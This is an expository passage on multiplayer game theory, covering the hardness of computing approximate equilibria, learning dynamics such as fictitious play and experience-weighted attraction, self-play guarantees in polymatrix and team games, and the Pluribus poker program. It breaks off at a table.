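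The number of players has more effect on the accuracy that is possible in polynomial time. An early algorithm for two players guarantees ε = 1/2 in three steps. Ada picks any action, Ben picks a best reply to it, and Ada finds a best reply to Ben's action. She then plays each of her two actions with probability 1/2. Ada plays a best reply to Ben half the time, and Ben's action is a best reply to the action Ada plays the other half, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching. Later algorithms lowered ε to 1/3. Li and Li (2026) reached about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, with an algorithm that OpenAI's Codex proposed and analysed. They also report a guarantee of 0.5 for three players.

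There is a standard way to extend such a guarantee to one more player. Suppose an algorithm achieves α for the existing players. The newcomer picks any action, and the others run the algorithm as if that action were fixed. The newcomer then moves probability p to a best reply. This leaves the newcomer able to gain at most 1 − p, and each of the others at most (1 − p)α + p. The two bounds are equal when both are 1/(2 − α). Starting from the three-player result, this gives the last three rows below:

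| Players | Most that any player can gain by deviating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

A guarantee of 1 is worthless because any strategies meet it. Deng and colleagues showed, under the same assumption about PPAD, that for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee ε. The best guarantee therefore approaches 1 as the number of players grows, for any polynomial-time algorithm and not only the known ones. They used AI tools to help find the proof.

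The proof starts from a hard two-player game and builds one with more players, each of whom submits a list of moves for the original game. A filtering rule pays 1 for very few lists and 0 for the rest, so the average payoff is close to 0. But unless the submitted lists reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could switch to a list that earns nearly 1 on average. Strategies that leave even some of the players unable to gain that much therefore reveal such an equilibrium, which is hard to compute. The theorem doesn't show that three players are enough for any particular ε, so 0.5 may not be the limit for three-player games.

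In polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from two-player games, the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of players grows. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a guarantee arbitrarily close to 1/2 for any number of players. So the decline in the table depends on payoffs that don't split into two-player games.

### Many players and compact games

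All these running times are relative to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With thirty players and two actions each, the table has 30 × 2^30 numbers, or about 32 billion, so an algorithm can run in time polynomial in the table's size and still be too slow to be useful. If the same players are in a polymatrix game where everyone plays everyone, the game can be described with only 3,480 numbers, 8 for each of the 435 pair games.

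For games with short descriptions, finding an approximate equilibrium can be PPAD-hard even at a fixed accuracy. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (Rubinstein, 2018) proves this for games in which a small circuit computes the payoffs. The proof uses two groups of players who each choose a number. Players in the first group want to match their counterparts in the second, who want to match the output of a function f applied to the first group's numbers. Everyone is satisfied only when the numbers are nearly a fixed point of f, meaning that f returns nearly the same numbers it was given, and finding such a point is as hard as End of the Line. The accuracy ε in the theorem is only 10^−8, but it stays the same however many players there are. A similar theorem is unlikely for a fixed number of players and an explicit payoff table, because quasi-polynomial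 algorithms exist for that case, so every problem in PPAD could then be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

Exact equilibria can be hard to compute even when a game is made up of games between pairs of players. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020), in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard*, showed that finding one is PPAD-hard even when the players stand in a line and each plays only with immediate neighbours. In their proof, each player has 400 actions. But if every pair's game is zero-sum, an equilibrium is easy to compute on any network.

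The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture implies that in large polymatrix games it is PPAD-hard to find strategies in which all but a small fraction of the players are close to a best reply, even when each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

### Why correlated equilibria stay easy

A correlated equilibrium is a lottery over outcomes, so the unknowns are the probabilities q of the outcomes. For each player i and each pair of actions a and b, a player told to play a must not gain by playing b instead:

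sum over the others' actions s of q(a, s) × [u_i(a, s) − u_i(b, s)] ≥ 0.

In the game of chicken, a driver told to swerve gains nothing by daring instead if 2 × q(swerve, dare) is at least q(swerve, swerve). The referee's lottery gives both outcomes probability 1/3, so it meets this condition.

These conditions are linear in q for any number of players, so a linear program can solve them. A Nash equilibrium also requires q to be a product of independent strategies, which introduces products of unknowns. Coarse correlated equilibria need even fewer conditions, which are also linear.

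The linear program for 30 players with two actions has about a billion unknowns but only 60 such conditions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used this imbalance to compute correlated equilibria in polynomial time for many compactly described games. Players who learn independently can also reach coarse correlated equilibria by keeping their regret low, and correlated equilibria by keeping a stricter form of regret low, which considers swapping each action for another. But Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) describes a proof by Babichenko and Rubinstein that no way of adapting to earlier rounds efficiently leads players to even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game. The proof does not rely on any assumption about PPAD.

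The positive results on computing correlated equilibria depend on each player having a manageable list of actions. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved that computing a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard for two players who each choose a point in a high-dimensional cube, if the error must be small and the lottery short enough to write down. The question is still open for games played in turns, such as poker.

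### Games with several steps

In a *Markov game*, the players' actions earn rewards and also move the game to a new state, where they act again. A player's plan for how to act in each state at each step is called a *policy*. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, a player has 2^100 policies that choose one action for every state and step, which is far too many to treat each one as an action in a one-shot game.

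Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) showed in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that the link between learning and equilibrium fails in Markov games. If PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, no efficient procedure can give every player low regret through independently chosen policies. This holds even for two players if policies can depend only on the current state and step. If policies can also depend on the history of play, the proof needs three players and a slightly stronger assumption. The proof uses techniques from hardness results for repeated games.

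The number of players has a clearer effect when the rules of the game are unknown. Any procedure then needs a number of trial episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power it has. In one-shot games, a polynomial number of trials is enough.

Foster and colleagues' proofs rely on the fact that independent learning produces a short mixture of independently chosen policies. In the games they construct, any such mixture that is a coarse correlated equilibrium would yield a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which one is hard to compute. Players can avoid this obstacle by sharing random numbers. In V-learning, they learn separately and then use shared randomness to assemble a coarse correlated equilibrium. The six researchers who studied correlated equilibria in the 2026 work have also shown how to compute them efficiently in Markov games with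 a fixed number of steps and players.

In games with no fixed end, researchers often look for *stationary* policies, which treat a state the same way whenever it comes up. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) lists computing stationary coarse correlated equilibria in two-player games among the problems that are PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds.

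## Whether learning settles down as players are added

The algorithms in the previous section require the whole game as input, whereas learners only adjust to what has happened so far. In two-player zero-sum games, this adjustment still leads to an equilibrium, at least when play is averaged over time. With more players it often doesn't, although the extra players are rarely the only reason.

### Low regret and average play

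Suppose Ada and Ben play a zero-sum game for many rounds, and each has an average regret of at most ε. Let v be Ada's average payoff per round, and let x̄ and ȳ be Ada's and Ben's average strategies over those rounds.

- Ada's low regret means that no fixed action would have earned her more than v + ε. What a fixed action earns depends only on how often Ben made each move, so nothing earns more than v + ε against ȳ.
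- Ben's low regret means that no fixed action of his would have held Ada below v − ε. So x̄ earns at least v − ε against anything.

So if Ada plays x̄ and Ben plays ȳ, Ada gets at least v − ε and can't get more than v + ε by switching. She therefore gains at most 2ε by switching, and the same is true for Ben. As regret shrinks towards zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

With a third player, the first step fails. What a fixed action earns Ada now depends on how often each pair of moves by Ben and Cal occurred, which can't be worked out from their separate averages. Suppose that in the majority game, Ben and Cal both repeat the moves 0, 0, 1, 1 while Ada repeats 0, 1, 0, 1. Ada averages −1/2, the same as she would have with either fixed action. Ben and Cal each average 1/4, and a fixed action would have earned them 0. Nobody has any regret, so the record is a coarse correlated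 equilibrium, but Ada loses half a coin per round, while every Nash equilibrium of the game pays her 0.

In two-player general-sum games, the argument fails at a different point. Ada's regret limits her payoff and Ben's limits his, but the two limits no longer involve the same number v. In the game of chicken, if both drivers swerve in half of the rounds and each dares alone in a quarter, each averages 5.25. Always daring would also have earned 5.25, so neither has any regret. But if they instead chose independently, each still daring a quarter of the time, they would average 5.06, and either could gain 0.19 by always daring.

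Even in two-player zero-sum games, the argument covers only average strategies. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) points to zero-sum games in which the current strategies of low-regret learners cycle or are *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow until the paths have little in common.

### Fictitious play

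In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, each player plays a best reply to how often the opponents have chosen each action so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games, these frequencies approach an equilibrium. They may do so slowly, because the general bound on the error after n rounds shrinks like n^(−1/(r + s − 2)) when the players have r and s actions. With ten actions each, halving the bound takes about 260,000 (2^18) times as many rounds.

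In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game in which fictitious play never settles down. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) describes its payoffs as similar to those of rock-paper-scissors. One version pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie, so the two players' payoffs don't add up to a constant. In the only equilibrium, both players choose all three moves equally often. Suppose they start with rock against scissors. The loser eventually switches to paper, the other player then switches to scissors, and the cycle continues. Each pairing lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest pairings always dominate the record of past moves and keep it from settling.

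The players benefit from this because one of them wins every round, whereas in equilibrium a third of the rounds are ties.

James Jordan introduced a three-player version of matching pennies in 1993. Ada, Ben and Cal each choose 0 or 1. Ada wins a point if her move differs from Ben's, Ben if his differs from Cal's, and Cal if his differs from Ada's. In the only equilibrium, all three choose by tossing fair coins. With two possible moves, the three can't all differ from each other, so somebody is always losing and has a reason to switch. If Ada and Ben start with 0 and Cal with 1, Ada switches first, then Cal, then Ben, then Ada again. Eventually, each stretch between switches lasts about as long as the previous two combined, and each player's share of 1s so far keeps swinging between about 19 and 81 per cent.

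Adding a third player can stop fictitious play from converging. With two players and two actions each, it always converges, except in some games with tied payoffs, so failure otherwise requires a third action or a third player. Adding the dummy player from earlier also turns Shapley's game into a three-player zero-sum game with the same cycle.

People may do better than fictitious play in such games. Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000) had subjects play three-person matching pennies with full information about the payoffs and each other's moves. They could not reject the hypothesis that the subjects played the equilibrium, which is weaker than showing that the subjects did play it.

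### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the problem extends beyond crude rules like fictitious play. They call a learning rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments can depend on everybody's strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that reacts only to current strategies leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with just one equilibrium.

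Their proof for Jordan's game starts by supposing that some uncoupled rule always leads to the equilibrium of this game and of all games with nearly the same payoffs. If Cal's prize for winning with a 0 rises slightly, Ada has to play 0 a little more often in equilibrium to keep Cal indifferent, while Ben and Cal still play fifty-fifty. Ada's rule must keep her strategy unchanged at this new equilibrium. But her rule can't depend on Cal's prize, so it must also keep her strategy unchanged in the original game when she plays 0 with this slightly higher probability and Ben and Cal play fifty-fifty.

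If Ada drifts away from one half, nothing about her own position pulls her back, and the same is true of Ben and Cal. In the matrix that describes how small deviations develop, the diagonal terms measure how each player's deviation affects its own growth. The sum of these terms equals the sum of the growth rates of all deviations. If that sum is zero, the deviations can't all die out.

Hart and Mas-Colell also construct a two-player example, in which each player chooses a point in a disc, so the result doesn't depend on having a third player. The theorem doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows that the payoffs add up to zero can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own. In a three-player zero-sum game, Ada can work out only the sum of Ben's and Cal's payoffs.

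The number of players matters more directly for learners who choose at random and look for a *pure equilibrium*, in which each player sticks to one action. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) summarises later theorems by Hart and Mas-Colell on learning rules that depend only on the last round. One such rule finds a pure equilibrium in every two-player game that has one, provided no payoffs are tied, but no such rule does this for three players with three actions each.

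Hart and Mas-Colell prove in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that remembering one more round is enough to fix this. A player repeats an action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best reply, and otherwise picks one at random. Play stops changing once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row. But this amounts to a search through all combinations of actions, so it can take extremely long with many players.

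According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), which contains the Babichenko-Rubinstein proof from the previous section, any uncoupled learning method can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players. This worst case holds when each player has two actions, even if the players only have to get within some fixed distance of an equilibrium.

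More memory also helps with mixed equilibria. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) considers learners that keep track of quantities besides their current strategies. For any isolated equilibrium in which the players use all their actions, some rule of this kind leads players to it if they start nearby, but no single rule works in every game.

### Random games with many players

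These theorems show that bad games exist, but not how common they are. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, approached this question by generating payoffs at random and letting players learn by a standard rule, *experience-weighted attraction*. Each player gives every action i a score Q_i, called its attraction, and updates it after each step:

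new Q_i = (1 − α) × old Q_i + the average payoff of i against the others' current strategies.

The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ_i). The *memory loss* α determines how quickly old payoffs fade. With α = 0.1, a payoff from ten steps ago counts for 35 per cent as much as a new one. The *intensity of choice* β determines how strongly the player favours actions with higher scores, and at β = 0 all actions are equally likely. If α is 0, the rule weights actions as Hedge does, the low-regret rule from earlier.

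A third parameter, Γ, describes the competition between players. In a game with p players, the payoffs of any two players for the same outcome have a correlation of Γ/(p − 1). The game is zero-sum when Γ = −1, payoffs are uncorrelated when Γ = 0, and all players have identical payoffs when Γ = p − 1. In zero-sum games, the correlation between any two players' payoffs therefore weakens as players are added, from −1 with two players to −1/2 with three and −0.1 with eleven.

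When learning is slow, α and β affect the outcome only through their ratio, α/β. If the ratio is large, the players forget quickly or react weakly, and learning reaches the same fixed point wherever it starts. If the ratio is small, the outcome depends on Γ. With negative Γ, strategies are mostly chaotic, or cycle near the boundary. In one three-player game with 20 actions, the probability of an action varied by a factor of up to 10^20. With positive Γ, learning usually settles down, but where it settles depends on the starting point.

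For games with very many actions, Sanders and colleagues also calculated the boundary between the two regimes. When Γ = 0, learning has a stable fixed point only if α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718:

| Players | Smallest stable α/β when Γ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

At α/β = 5, for example, learning is barely stable with ten players and unstable with eleven. The same formula becomes accurate for all negative Γ as the number of players grows, so for any given α/β, learning in competitive games no longer settles down once there are enough players.

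The difference between two players and three is clearest in zero-sum games. With two players, any memory loss makes learning stable, and chaos appears only in the limit where α/β goes to zero. With three or more, chaos occurs over a range of α/β values.

The simulations support the formula, but they had to be small because the payoff tables grow quickly as players are added. Sanders and colleagues simulated games of two players with 50 actions each, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4. The unstable region grew with the number of players, as predicted. In the five-player games it was consistently smaller than the theory implies, probably because the theory assumes infinitely many actions and these players had only four.

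A more important qualification concerns the units of β. When opponents randomise over many actions, the average payoffs of a player's own actions become very similar, and more so with each added opponent. Sanders and colleagues compensate by multiplying β by √N for every additional player, where N is the number of actions. This is reasonable, since players in large games would otherwise choose almost at random, but the result depends on this scaling. With 20 actions and β in its original units, the boundary falls from 0.37 for two players to 0.12 for three, so adding a player without adjusting β makes learning more stable.

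A stable fixed point isn't necessarily a good outcome either. It is an exact Nash equilibrium only in the limit as α goes to zero, and Pangallo and colleagues note that players who forget quickly or react weakly can settle on near-random play far from any equilibrium.

Random games can also support a more optimistic conclusion. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) studied random games that have a pure equilibrium. About 63 per cent of random games with many actions have one. They call such a game *connected* if players, switching to best replies one at a time, can get from any combination of actions that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games that are connected approaches 0 for two players, 98.7 per cent for three and 99.998 per cent for four. In a connected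 game, players are certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually if each one randomly either repeats their last action or switches to a best reply.

By this measure, a third player makes learning much easier. Two players who always choose their best replies can get trapped in a cycle, but a third player's moves usually let them escape it. (Two players can also escape if they accept any improvement instead of insisting on the best one.) The two results don't contradict each other, because the learners are different. Johnston and colleagues' learners jump between single actions at random until they happen to reach an equilibrium, which could take an extremely long time, while Sanders and colleagues' learners adjust their probabilities smoothly and never search.

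### Counting neighbours instead of players

In Sanders and colleagues' games, every player affects every other player. Hussain and colleagues studied polymatrix games on networks, in which agents play only with their neighbours. Their agents use *Q-learning*, which in this setting is nearly the same rule. They choose action i with probability proportional to exp(Q_i/T), where Q_i is a running average of the action's payoffs and T, the *exploration rate*, has the same role as α/β.

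They proved that learning converges to a single fixed point from every start if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > ½ × σ × (the largest number of neighbours that any agent has).

Here σ measures how far the pair games are from being zero-sum. If every pair game is zero-sum, σ is 0 and any positive exploration rate is enough. The total number of agents doesn't appear in the condition.

In a network version of Shapley's game, σ is 2. With 15 agents, the condition requires T to be above 2 on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, and above 14 if everyone plays everyone else. The threshold on the ring would still be 2 with a thousand agents. If all links carry the same game, a sharper condition replaces the number of neighbours with another measure of how connected the network is. For a star with 15 agents, this measure is only about 3.7, even though the central agent has 14 neighbours.

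These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so learning could be stable with much less exploration. Hussain and colleagues therefore searched for the lowest exploration rate at which simulated agents converged. That rate stayed the same on rings of different sizes and rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents in fully connected networks, as the theory predicts.

Part of this increase comes from adding up payoffs across neighbours. An agent with 14 neighbours receives the sum of the payoffs from 14 games, so its payoffs vary about seven times as much as those of an agent with two. If agents received the average instead, σ would shrink as the number of neighbours grew, and the condition would be the same for the ring and the fully connected network. The condition depends on how much all the other agents together can affect an agent's payoffs, which grows with the number of players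 only if each new player adds to that combined effect.

Exploration also has a drawback, because agents that explore don't always play their best action. If T is 1 and an agent plays the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time, it could raise its payoff by 0.22 by always playing that action. Hussain and colleagues propose starting with high exploration rates and repeatedly lowering the rate of the agent that could gain most by deviating, until learning stops converging. In 500 random ring games with 15 agents, this generally brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. However, somebody has to monitor all the agents and set their exploration rates.

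### Why exploration helps

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains this effect in stochastic games, another name for the Markov games of the previous section. Its agents estimate the long-term value of each action and gradually shift towards the better ones.

Learning without exploration may stretch and fold a cloud of slightly different starting strategies, but the cloud's volume, suitably weighted, stays the same. The cloud therefore can't shrink to a point, so no equilibrium in which the agents use all their actions can attract all nearby strategies. This is closely related to Hart and Mas-Colell's argument that nothing pulls a player back.

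Exploration can stabilize learning by weakening every preference between actions at a constant rate η. An equilibrium is stable exactly when η is larger than the fastest rate at which small deviations would otherwise grow. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not rule this out, because the agents generally settle on a point that is not an exact Nash equilibrium.

Geng and colleagues' theory covers any number of agents, but both of its worked examples have only two agents. In a version of matching pennies with two states, learning without exploration was chaotic when the agents cared a lot about the future. With exploration set to η = 0.1, all ten simulated paths converged. In a prisoner's dilemma where defection damages the environment, moderate exploration led to cooperation from every starting point, but too much exploration undermined cooperation. The theory's condition doesn't show whether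 more agents need more exploration, because the growth rate of deviations must be calculated separately for each game.

### How far random games represent real ones

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), the two-player study that Sanders and colleagues extended, Galla and Farmer argue that random games are informative because any given game could be drawn. They also compared their learning parameters with economists' estimates from experiments with people, and found that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used games with few actions, and the estimates varied a lot from game to game.

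A game that can be drawn at random may still be extremely unlikely to be drawn. In a random game, if one of a hundred opponents changes their action, a player's payoff becomes a new random number. In most markets or fisheries, one more participant changes a player's payoff slightly and in a predictable direction. The random model therefore gives each opponent far more influence than many real games do, and the network results suggest that this influence is what makes learning unstable.

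The public goods game is a clear exception to the random-game results. Keeping the money earns 1 − k/n more than contributing, whatever the others do, so no player's learning depends on anyone else's. Under experience-weighted attraction, the probability of contributing converges to

1/(1 + exp((1 − k/n)β/α))

from any starting point, with any number of players and any positive memory loss. With k = 2, four players and α/β = 0.1, this is 0.7 per cent. Learning settles down perfectly well here, and the problem is where it settles.

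However, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that learning can be chaotic in a large, varied population even when the agents' interests are strongly aligned. The chaos makes the best equilibria for the group unstable and leaves every agent worse off. The population's average behaviour still converges when averaged over time, but this doesn't prevent the losses because agents earn their payoffs in individual rounds.

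## When self-play works in games with many players

With more than two players, low-regret self-play may not lead to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy may not be safe. But some many-player games have a structure that restores one or both of these guarantees. Self-play has also produced strong programs for games without a theoretical guarantee that it would.

### Zero-sum games on a network

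A polymatrix game, in which neighbours on a network play two-player games, is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to zero, even if the payoffs in each pair game don't. Cai and colleagues give the example of evaders who each choose an exit and inspectors who each check one exit in their own area. An evader who gets out wins 1, and an inspector wins 1 for every evader caught. The total always equals the number of evaders, so subtracting a constant makes the game zero-sum. But the payoffs in the game between one evader and one inspector add up to 1 if the evader uses an exit in that inspector's area, and to 0 otherwise. Cai and colleagues also show how to rewrite any zero-sum polymatrix game so that each pair's payoffs have a constant sum, without changing any player's total payoff.

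Equilibria are easy to find in these games. To find one, we add up what each player could earn with a best reply to the others' current strategies. This sum is at least zero, because a best reply earns at least as much as the current strategy and the current payoffs add up to zero. It equals zero only if everybody is playing a best reply, so an equilibrium is a set of strategies that minimises the sum. A linear program can find the minimum because the payoff of an action in a polymatrix game never involves the product of two opponents' probabilities.

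Low-regret learning works for a similar reason. The payoff a player would have got from a fixed action depends only on how often each neighbour made each move, not on which moves coincided. If nobody has any regret, each player has earned at least as much as a best reply to the others' average strategies would earn. Total earnings are always zero, so these best-reply payoffs add up to at most zero, and the average strategies therefore form an equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most ε, nobody can gain more than nε by deviating from the averages. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends the result to Markov games in which a single player controls the transition out of each state.

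However, the equilibrium that the learners find may not be safe. In an example from Cai and colleagues, Ada always shows heads. Ben wins a coin from Ada if his side differs from hers and loses one to her otherwise. He also wins a coin from Cal if their sides match and loses one to him otherwise. Ben has to show both players the same side. If Cal shows heads, Ben breaks even whatever he does. If Ben then always shows tails, Ada loses a coin and Cal wins one. If he tosses a fair coin instead, all three average zero. Both are equilibria, but their payoffs differ, so the game has no single value. Cal's strategy isn't safe, because he loses a coin if Ben shows heads. He could guarantee an average of zero by tossing a coin, but he doesn't do that in any equilibrium.

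Equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable either. If three players play matching pennies in a circle, "all heads" and "all tails" are both equilibria, but if one player follows the second and plays tails while the others play heads, someone loses two coins.

### How far a game is from a set of pair games

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, identify further conditions a game must meet for strategies from self-play to be safe against new opponents. They define a strategy's *vulnerability* as its payoff against its training partners' average strategies minus its lowest possible payoff against new opponents, who are assumed to randomise independently.

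One of their examples has a vulnerable equilibrium. Ada can relax or defend, and Ben and Cal can each attack Ada or each other. An attack on Ada takes a coin from her if she is relaxing. In the equilibrium, Ada relaxes while Ben and Cal attack each other, and their attacks cancel out. If only Ben switched to attacking Ada, he would take a coin from her but lose one to Cal, so he would gain nothing, and the same is true of Cal. But if both switch, Ada loses two coins.

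The problem is that Ben and Cal would each like to change their behaviour towards Ada, and only their games with each other hold them back. MacQueen and Wright call a polymatrix game *subgame stable* with error γ if, at every equilibrium of the whole game, nobody could gain more than γ in any one pair game by deviating in that game alone. They also need a measure for games that don't split exactly into pairs. Let δ be the largest difference in any player's payoff between the real game and the constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates it. If the approximating game is also subgame stable when players are only close to equilibrium, then with n players

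vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

Each opponent can affect Ada only through the pair game between them. That game has a constant sum, so Ada loses what the opponent gains, which is at most γ. She has at most n − 1 opponents, and the approximation adds an error of up to δ to each of the two payoffs in the definition of vulnerability. In the attack game, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the bound is 2, which is exactly the most Ada can lose. For the majority game, the best approximation is a game that gives every player −1/4 whatever they do. This makes δ 3/4 and the bound 1.5, which is useless because payoffs in the majority game never differ by more than 1.5.

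For self-play to work, a game only has to be close to polymatrix for the strategies players actually use. In MacQueen and Wright's "Bad Card" game, one of three players gets a bad card and the others get good ones. The player with the bad card can fold, ending the game, or call. If they call, the other two each call or fold, and the bad card wins only if both fold. No sum of pair payoffs can reproduce this rule. But folding a good card is always a mistake, and low-regret learners stop doing it. Without that action, the game splits exactly into pair games.

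MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two betting rounds, and one private card per player. They trained 900 sets of strategies by self-play, using a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard low-regret method for poker. They divided these into 30 groups and, for each group, looked for a polymatrix game that fitted its strategies. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound on vulnerability of about 0.026. When they matched strategies from different training runs against each other, the bound was between 1.9 and 3.1 times the actual vulnerability. Self-play also came within 0.017 of a Nash equilibrium, although earlier researchers had reached only 0.130 and concluded that the method didn't work for this game.

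These results are good, but the same algorithm produced all the opponents, and they played fairly similarly. The largest difference between any two sets of strategies in a group was typically 0.22, on a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (no overlap). So the experiment shows that self-taught players are safe against each other in Leduc poker, but it doesn't test them against people or against opponents who want to hurt a particular player.

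By contrast, MacQueen and Wright also ran the procedure on a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One player sees which of two hands chance has dealt and gives one of two signals, and everyone wins 1 if the other two players both guess the hand. Either signal can stand for either hand. Some training runs learned one convention and some the other, so players from different runs could lose the whole prize when they played together. The procedure's best approximation gave everyone 0.5 regardless of what they did, with δ = 0.5. The bound correctly allowed for a loss of 1.

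### Two teams

Some games with many players are contests between two sides. In the zero-sum team games that Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied in 1997, teammates receive identical payoffs and face a single adversary. As in the majority game, teammates who share a coin act as one player. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) notes that this reduces the contest to a two-player zero-sum game.

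Suppose Ben and Cal each go left or right while Ada guards one side. They win 1 if they both go to the side Ada isn't guarding. If they share a coin toss, they win half the time. If they toss separate coins, they win only a quarter of the time, and they can't guarantee more than that when they choose independently. If they go left with probabilities y and z, Ada can hold them to the smaller of yz and (1 − y)(1 − z). The product of these two numbers is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. If ten teammates all have to meet, they still win half the time with a shared coin, but only once in 1,024 attempts with separate coins.

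A team's *team-maxmin* value is the most it can guarantee without shared randomness. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) recounts that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than this, and the worst one can give it much less. In one equilibrium of the example, Ada guards the right and Ben and Cal both go right. Ben and Cal win nothing, but neither can do better by switching alone, so teammates who learn separately could get stuck there.

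Shared randomness is harder to use when teammates have private information. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes devices that coordinate the team only before the game from those that also send recommendations during it. Bridge partners, for example, can agree on a system beforehand but can't discuss their cards during play. A team that can coordinate only beforehand resembles a single player who forgets one partner's cards when it is the other's turn. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) uses this correspondence to study team games and games with forgetful players together. The minimax theorem therefore still gives the team a value, but computing its best strategy is hard, as *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points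 out.

### Very large populations

In a large population of similar players, each player can often respond to the population's average behavior instead of to each opponent separately. This approximation is called the *mean-field limit*. It applies most directly to symmetric games in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and on the share of the population choosing each action. An equilibrium of the limit is a set of shares for which every action in use is a best reply. At equilibrium these shares stay fixed, and so does the environment each player faces.

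Suppose n drivers choose between a motorway, where the delay equals the share of drivers using it, and a back road with a constant delay of 2/3. In the limit of many drivers, two thirds take the motorway. If each of n drivers takes the motorway with probability 2/3, the expected delay there is slightly above 2/3, because each driver adds to the traffic. A driver could reduce their expected delay by 2/(9n) by always taking the back road, which is about 0.02 with ten drivers and 0.0002 with a thousand.

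In the limit of many players, each player also regains some of the safety that is lost when a third player joins a two-player game. If two of a thousand drivers behave unexpectedly, the delay on the motorway changes by at most 0.002. A driver still has no protection against hundreds of others changing their behaviour together.

The mean-field approximation is poor when one player can make a large difference. Suppose 1,000 people share a benefit worth 2 to each of them if at least 500 contribute, and contributing costs 1. If exactly 500 contribute, each contributor gets 1 and would get 0 by withdrawing, so this is an equilibrium. In the mean-field limit nobody affects the outcome, so every contributor should withdraw. This disagreement remains in larger populations because the benefit depends on a threshold. The approximation is also poor if players mostly interact with a few neighbours, or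 if a few players are much larger than the rest.

Self-play seems to suit these games because one strategy can represent the whole population, but it may not converge. For example, if all drivers choose whichever of two roads was faster yesterday, they will all switch back and forth between them. Averaging over past days fixes the problem in this example because a road becomes less attractive as more people use it. In other games, people prefer to do what many others are doing, so learning can have several possible end points.

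### Pluribus

None of these structures is known to apply to six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, but self-play produced a very strong program for it. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm describe Pluribus, which Facebook AI presented as the first program to beat top professionals in a major benchmark game with more than two players or teams. (Dota 2, a video game at which programs had already beaten top players, has five players on each side. Brown and Sandholm count it as a two-player game, because teammates have the same goal and can communicate freely.)

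Pluribus first computed a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, by playing against copies of itself without human data. After each simulated hand, the program worked out what one of the players would have earned with other actions, and made the actions with the most accumulated regret more likely. To keep the game manageable, it treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices at the time.

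During play, Pluribus followed the blueprint for most of the first betting round and then searched for a better strategy. The search looked a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, it let each player follow either the blueprint or one of three variants, which folded more often, called more often or raised more often. This discouraged one-sided strategies that an opponent could easily punish. Pluribus also computed what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets would not reveal its cards. It never adapted to particular opponents.

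Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats:

| | One Pluribus, five professionals | Five copies of Pluribus, one professional |
|---|---|---|
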